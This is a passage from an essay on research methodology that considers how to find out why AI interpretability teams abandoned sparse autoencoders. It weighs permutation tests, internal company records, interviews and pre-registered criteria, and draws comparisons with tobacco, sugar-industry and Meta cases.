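If two of five institutions were exposed, there are 120 / (2 × 6) = 10 possible assignments. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give an estimate at least as extreme as the observed one. Since the real assignment is one of the ten, the p-value can't be below 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

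Suppose that SAE use falls by 40 and 35 points at the two exposed institutions, and by 12, 10 and 8 points at the other three. The average falls are 37.5 and 10 points, a gap of 27.5. No other choice of two institutions gives a larger gap, but the p-value is still 0.1.

With three exposed and three unexposed institutions, there are 20 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, provided that the researchers specified the direction of the effect beforehand. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) reports that a test of this kind performs well with that few groups. Adding universities lowers the limit much further, since four companies and 20 universities give 10,626 possible assignments. But *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that these tests perform badly when the exposed groups are systematically larger or smaller than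 the rest, as these companies would be. The links between the companies would weaken the result further.

*Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) proposes shuffling the time periods as well as the groups, which produces many more permutations. This would give a finer p-value without adding institutions. But it would treat the quarters as interchangeable, which is hard to defend because sparse autoencoders went from new to widely criticised in about two years. A count of papers can therefore make one explanation more plausible, but can't establish it statistically.

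### Records inside the companies

Internal records are harder to get and much closer to the decisions themselves.

| Record | Would favour shared evidence | Would favour incentives | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated planning documents | Plans to continue with SAEs until the test results came in | Plans to move people to product work before the tests | Authors give the reasons they expect managers to like |
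| Computing and staff allocations | Cuts after the results, wherever research was failing | Earlier cuts, or cuts that spared failing work close to a product | People leave by choice, and a chip shortage affects everyone |
| Rejected proposals | Managers objected to poor results | Managers objected that no product needed the work | Researchers do not submit ideas they expect to fail |
| Unpublished results | Early failures that explain an apparently premature move | Successes with SAEs that the company ignored | Teams document failed experiments badly |

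If the teams were reacting to a common shock, their plans would cite a new model or an incident and barely discuss SAEs. Plans that cite another team's decision instead of any test would be evidence of imitation.

According to *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, medical researchers can compare published studies with trial registers, ethics committees' files, regulators' data, and internal documents that companies release through litigation or other means. Interpretability research has no trial register, and a lawsuit over SAEs is hard to imagine. Outsiders would probably need companies to give them access voluntarily, and the companies that agreed might be the ones that expected to look good.

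Internal documents do not always contradict a company's public statements. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* compares the two at Philip Morris, which long denied that nicotine was addictive. An internal slide deck from 1995 suggests that the company's scientists doubted that nicotine was the only cause of addiction to smoking. Similarly, a laboratory's files might show that its researchers believed SAEs had failed, but not that managers reassigned them for that reason.

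### Cases in which internal records explained a decision

Philip Morris is also the clearest known case in which internal evidence shows why a company stopped a line of research. Victor DeNoble, who worked in a company laboratory that studied nicotine in rats, described its closure in *Written Direct*, sworn testimony for the US government's lawsuit against the company. The laboratory had found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a hallmark of a drug with potential for abuse. In July 1983 managers made DeNoble withdraw an accepted journal paper on this finding. In January 1984 they told the laboratory to expand, but on 5 April they closed it and told DeNoble to stop the experiments and kill the animals. The explanation was that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

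Other records support this account. MUSC's online exhibit *1980 – 1999 Cigarette Marketers Try to Hold On* quotes a July 1983 letter in which an outside lawyer called nicotine research "ill advised from a litigation point of view". The blog Blackstone Today (2009) reproduces a 2006 federal court finding that tobacco companies had suppressed and terminated research to protect themselves from lawsuits and regulation.

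The laboratory closed more than eight months after the letter quoted in the exhibit, and the order to expand came in between, yet the exhibit describes the closure as coming within days of legal advice. The lawyers may have repeated their advice, or something else may have prompted the final decision. An investigation of SAEs would face the same difficulty, because the explanations often differ on whether a finding or a business decision came first.

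Counting papers would have given a false picture of this laboratory, because the company valued some research that never appeared in print. DeNoble testified that managers encouraged him to publish only one study, which found no change in rats' behaviour when they stopped receiving nicotine. The managers were also very interested in his work on acetaldehyde, a chemical in smoke that strengthened nicotine's effect. They kept that work confidential and for a time referred to the chemical only by a code name.

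Internal documents from the sugar industry established the date of a decision but not the motive. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) uses a trade foundation's files to study Project 259, which compared the effects of sugar and starch on rats. Early results suggested that sugar might affect fats in the blood and raise levels of an enzyme associated with bladder cancer. In September 1970 the foundation's vice president of research described the project's value as "nil". The foundation had supported the project for 27 months but refused to fund the 12 more weeks needed to finish it.

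Kearns and colleagues infer that the foundation wanted to avoid damaging results. This is plausible, since the foundation had treated the findings as informative in its own reports. But the project had also run well past its original 15 months, partly because equipment arrived late, and the foundation was reviewing all its research at the time. The files that Kearns and colleagues cite contain no statement that the results were the reason.

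Meta's Project Mercury is closer to the dispute over SAEs because the company says the method failed. In 2020 its scientists studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week and found that they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. American school districts allege in a court filing that Meta stopped the research because of these findings (Carrier Management, 2025). A Meta spokesman replied that the study was a pilot meant to remove the influence of participants' expectations, and that it ended because it failed to do so (LegalReader).

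One way to test such a reply is to look at what the company did next. A company that abandons a flawed study but still wants the answer should fund a better one. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that later documents suggest Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. The interpretability teams did look for other methods after SAEs disappointed them, which makes their scientific explanation easier to believe. They also had less to hide, because an SAE's failure does not make a chatbot look dangerous.

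### Interviewing people who have left

Former employees can explain decisions that nobody wrote down. They can say which results circulated before publication, who argued against a change, and what managers asked for in meetings. Several researchers who worked on SAEs have since changed employers, so an interviewer could ask one person about more than one company and compare the answers.

Hindsight makes recollections less reliable. People who know how something turned out tend to remember it as more predictable than it seemed at the time. A researcher who had mild doubts about SAEs in the summer of 2024 may now remember expecting the results of early 2025, which would make the shared-evidence explanation look stronger than it is. Someone who resigned over a company's conduct may remember an ordinary budget cut as the first sign of commercial pressure.

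DeNoble's testimony gives a small example of documents correcting memory. He remembered a colleague predicting cigarette sales from two chemicals with over 80% accuracy, but the figure in the meeting notes was 96%. He could not recall exactly why he had to withdraw his paper, although he remembered the day and hour the laboratory closed. The SAE pivots were mostly gradual, so people are likely to remember them less well than a sudden closure.

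Interviewers can reduce the problem by asking what people did in a given month before asking why, and by requesting emails or notes from the time. They should also speak to people who opposed the change and people who stayed.

Confidentiality agreements limit who will talk. DeNoble's agreement had no end date. After he presented some of his results at a conference in 1986, a company lawyer warned him in a letter that he had breached it. If former AI researchers face similar terms, those who speak may be unusually angry at the company or loyal to it.

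### Criteria written in advance

A team's next change of direction will be much easier to explain if the team writes down beforehand what would cause it. For example, a team might commit to stopping work on natural language autoencoders if, by the end of 2027, they had not outperformed both a linear probe and asking the model directly in at least 10 of 20 audits. The team would give the document to an outsider who could confirm the date.

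If the method failed the criterion and the team stopped, the evidence would be enough to explain the decision. If it passed and the team still stopped, there was another reason, and the team's plans might show whether it was a product or an outside event. If it failed and the team carried on, the criterion did not reflect what the team wanted from the method.

The criterion has to be specific. Google DeepMind's remark that it might return to SAEs after significant progress on the method's core problems would be consistent with almost any later decision. Commercial interests can influence even an exact criterion if managers choose the tasks, and a team that already knows the likely result can choose a threshold that gives the outcome it prefers. Both problems are smaller if outsiders help choose the tasks before anyone runs them.

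### Reviewers who do not know whose evidence it is

A blinded review would test whether the evidence justified what the teams did. An organiser would collect the results available on a set date, such as 31 March 2025, remove the names of people and institutions, and give the method a neutral name. Reviewers would then say whether they would keep improving the method, keep using it as a tool, and keep full understanding as a goal.

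If most reviewers would have stopped improving SAEs but kept the goal, the evidence could explain Google DeepMind's first move but not its second. The organiser could also tell a random half of the reviewers which institution produced each result. If knowing that a respected laboratory had turned against SAEs led those reviewers to judge SAEs more harshly, imitation would become a more plausible explanation.

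Interpretability researchers would probably recognise the best-known studies even with the names removed. Statisticians or neuroscientists would be less likely to recognise them, but they know less about what a disappointing result implies for language models. All of them would be judging in hindsight, now that people in the field talk about SAEs as a disappointment. Even if they all agreed that the evidence justified changing course, the teams might have done so for other reasons.

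### Whether teams return to SAEs

The four explanations imply different outcomes if someone built a much better SAE. To test this fairly, researchers would have to commit to the tasks and rival methods before training it. The new SAE should beat dense probes, steering vectors and prompts, and clearly beat partly random SAEs. Lower reconstruction error alone would not be enough. An outside group should repeat the result and then release the trained SAEs for free, so that others could try them without paying to train their own.

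Teams could then try the new SAE with little effort, and within about six months outsiders could see which teams had published a test of it. If a team still showed no interest after its main complaint had been fixed, that would count against the shared-evidence explanation. It would suggest imitation if teams returned to SAEs only after a leading laboratory did.

Comparing how laboratories respond to two different SAE improvements would provide more evidence than looking at one. Suppose one new SAE is better at catching misuse and another is better at finding unexpected concepts. If a chatbot company adopted only the first while still saying it wanted to discover unknown problems, that would be some of the strongest evidence for the incentive explanation. If that explanation is right, universities should adopt the second at least as readily as the first.

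If a team did not return to SAEs, that would be harder to interpret. By then the team may have lost the people who knew how to work with SAEs, or its newer tools may have improved enough that beating the 2025 baselines no longer matters. A company might also adopt the new SAE privately, and outsiders would wrongly conclude that it had not returned.
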